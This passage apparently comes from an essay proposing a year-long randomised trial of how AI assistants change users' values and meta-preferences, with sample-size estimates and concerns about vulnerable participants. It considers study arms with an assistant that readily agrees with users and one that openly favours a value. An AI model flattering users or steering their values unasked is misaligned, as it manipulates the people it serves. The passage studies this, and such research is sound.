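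The evidence so far suggests that AI systems have modest and mostly temporary effects on single opinions. It isn't enough to conclude the same about values or about years of use. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI. Neither found a lasting benefit to well-being, but a person's values can change without making her happier or sadder.

### A year with an assistant

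To better measure how far AI assistants change what people value, a study would have to last at least a year and randomly assign people to assistants. One group might get an assistant that readily agrees with them, another an assistant that asks for their view before it gives a verdict, and a third an assistant that openly favours some value, such as ambition over leisure. A fourth group would use only a search engine, to show how people's preferences develop without an assistant.

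Before they began, participants would answer questions about facts, their opinions and the trade-offs they would make. They would also say which of their preferences they endorsed, which changes they would welcome, and which ways of being changed they would refuse. Some questions should require them to give something up to back their answer. For example, a man who says he wants to care less about his career could choose whether to pay £20 for an assistant that reminds him to leave the office. The researchers would ask the same questions every few months, and again six months after taking the assistants away.

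The most informative participants would be those whose values had changed. If a woman said at the start that she hoped to become more patient, and she did, her meta-preferences favour the change. If she said she would hate to become less ambitious, but she did and is now glad, she is in Alice's position, and the researchers could measure how often that happens. They would have to keep their own record of the original answers, because people readily accept a false record of what they once said.

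If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an experiment would need about 2,450 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between them. Adjusting for each person's starting score would reduce the number.

Averages could also hide a large effect on a few people. If an assistant moved 2% of its users by 30 points and had no effect on the rest, the group's average would shift by only 0.6 points. The researchers would therefore need to recruit extra participants who are lonely, in crisis or already dependent on a chatbot. But it would be hardest to justify testing an assistant that might change people's values on these participants.
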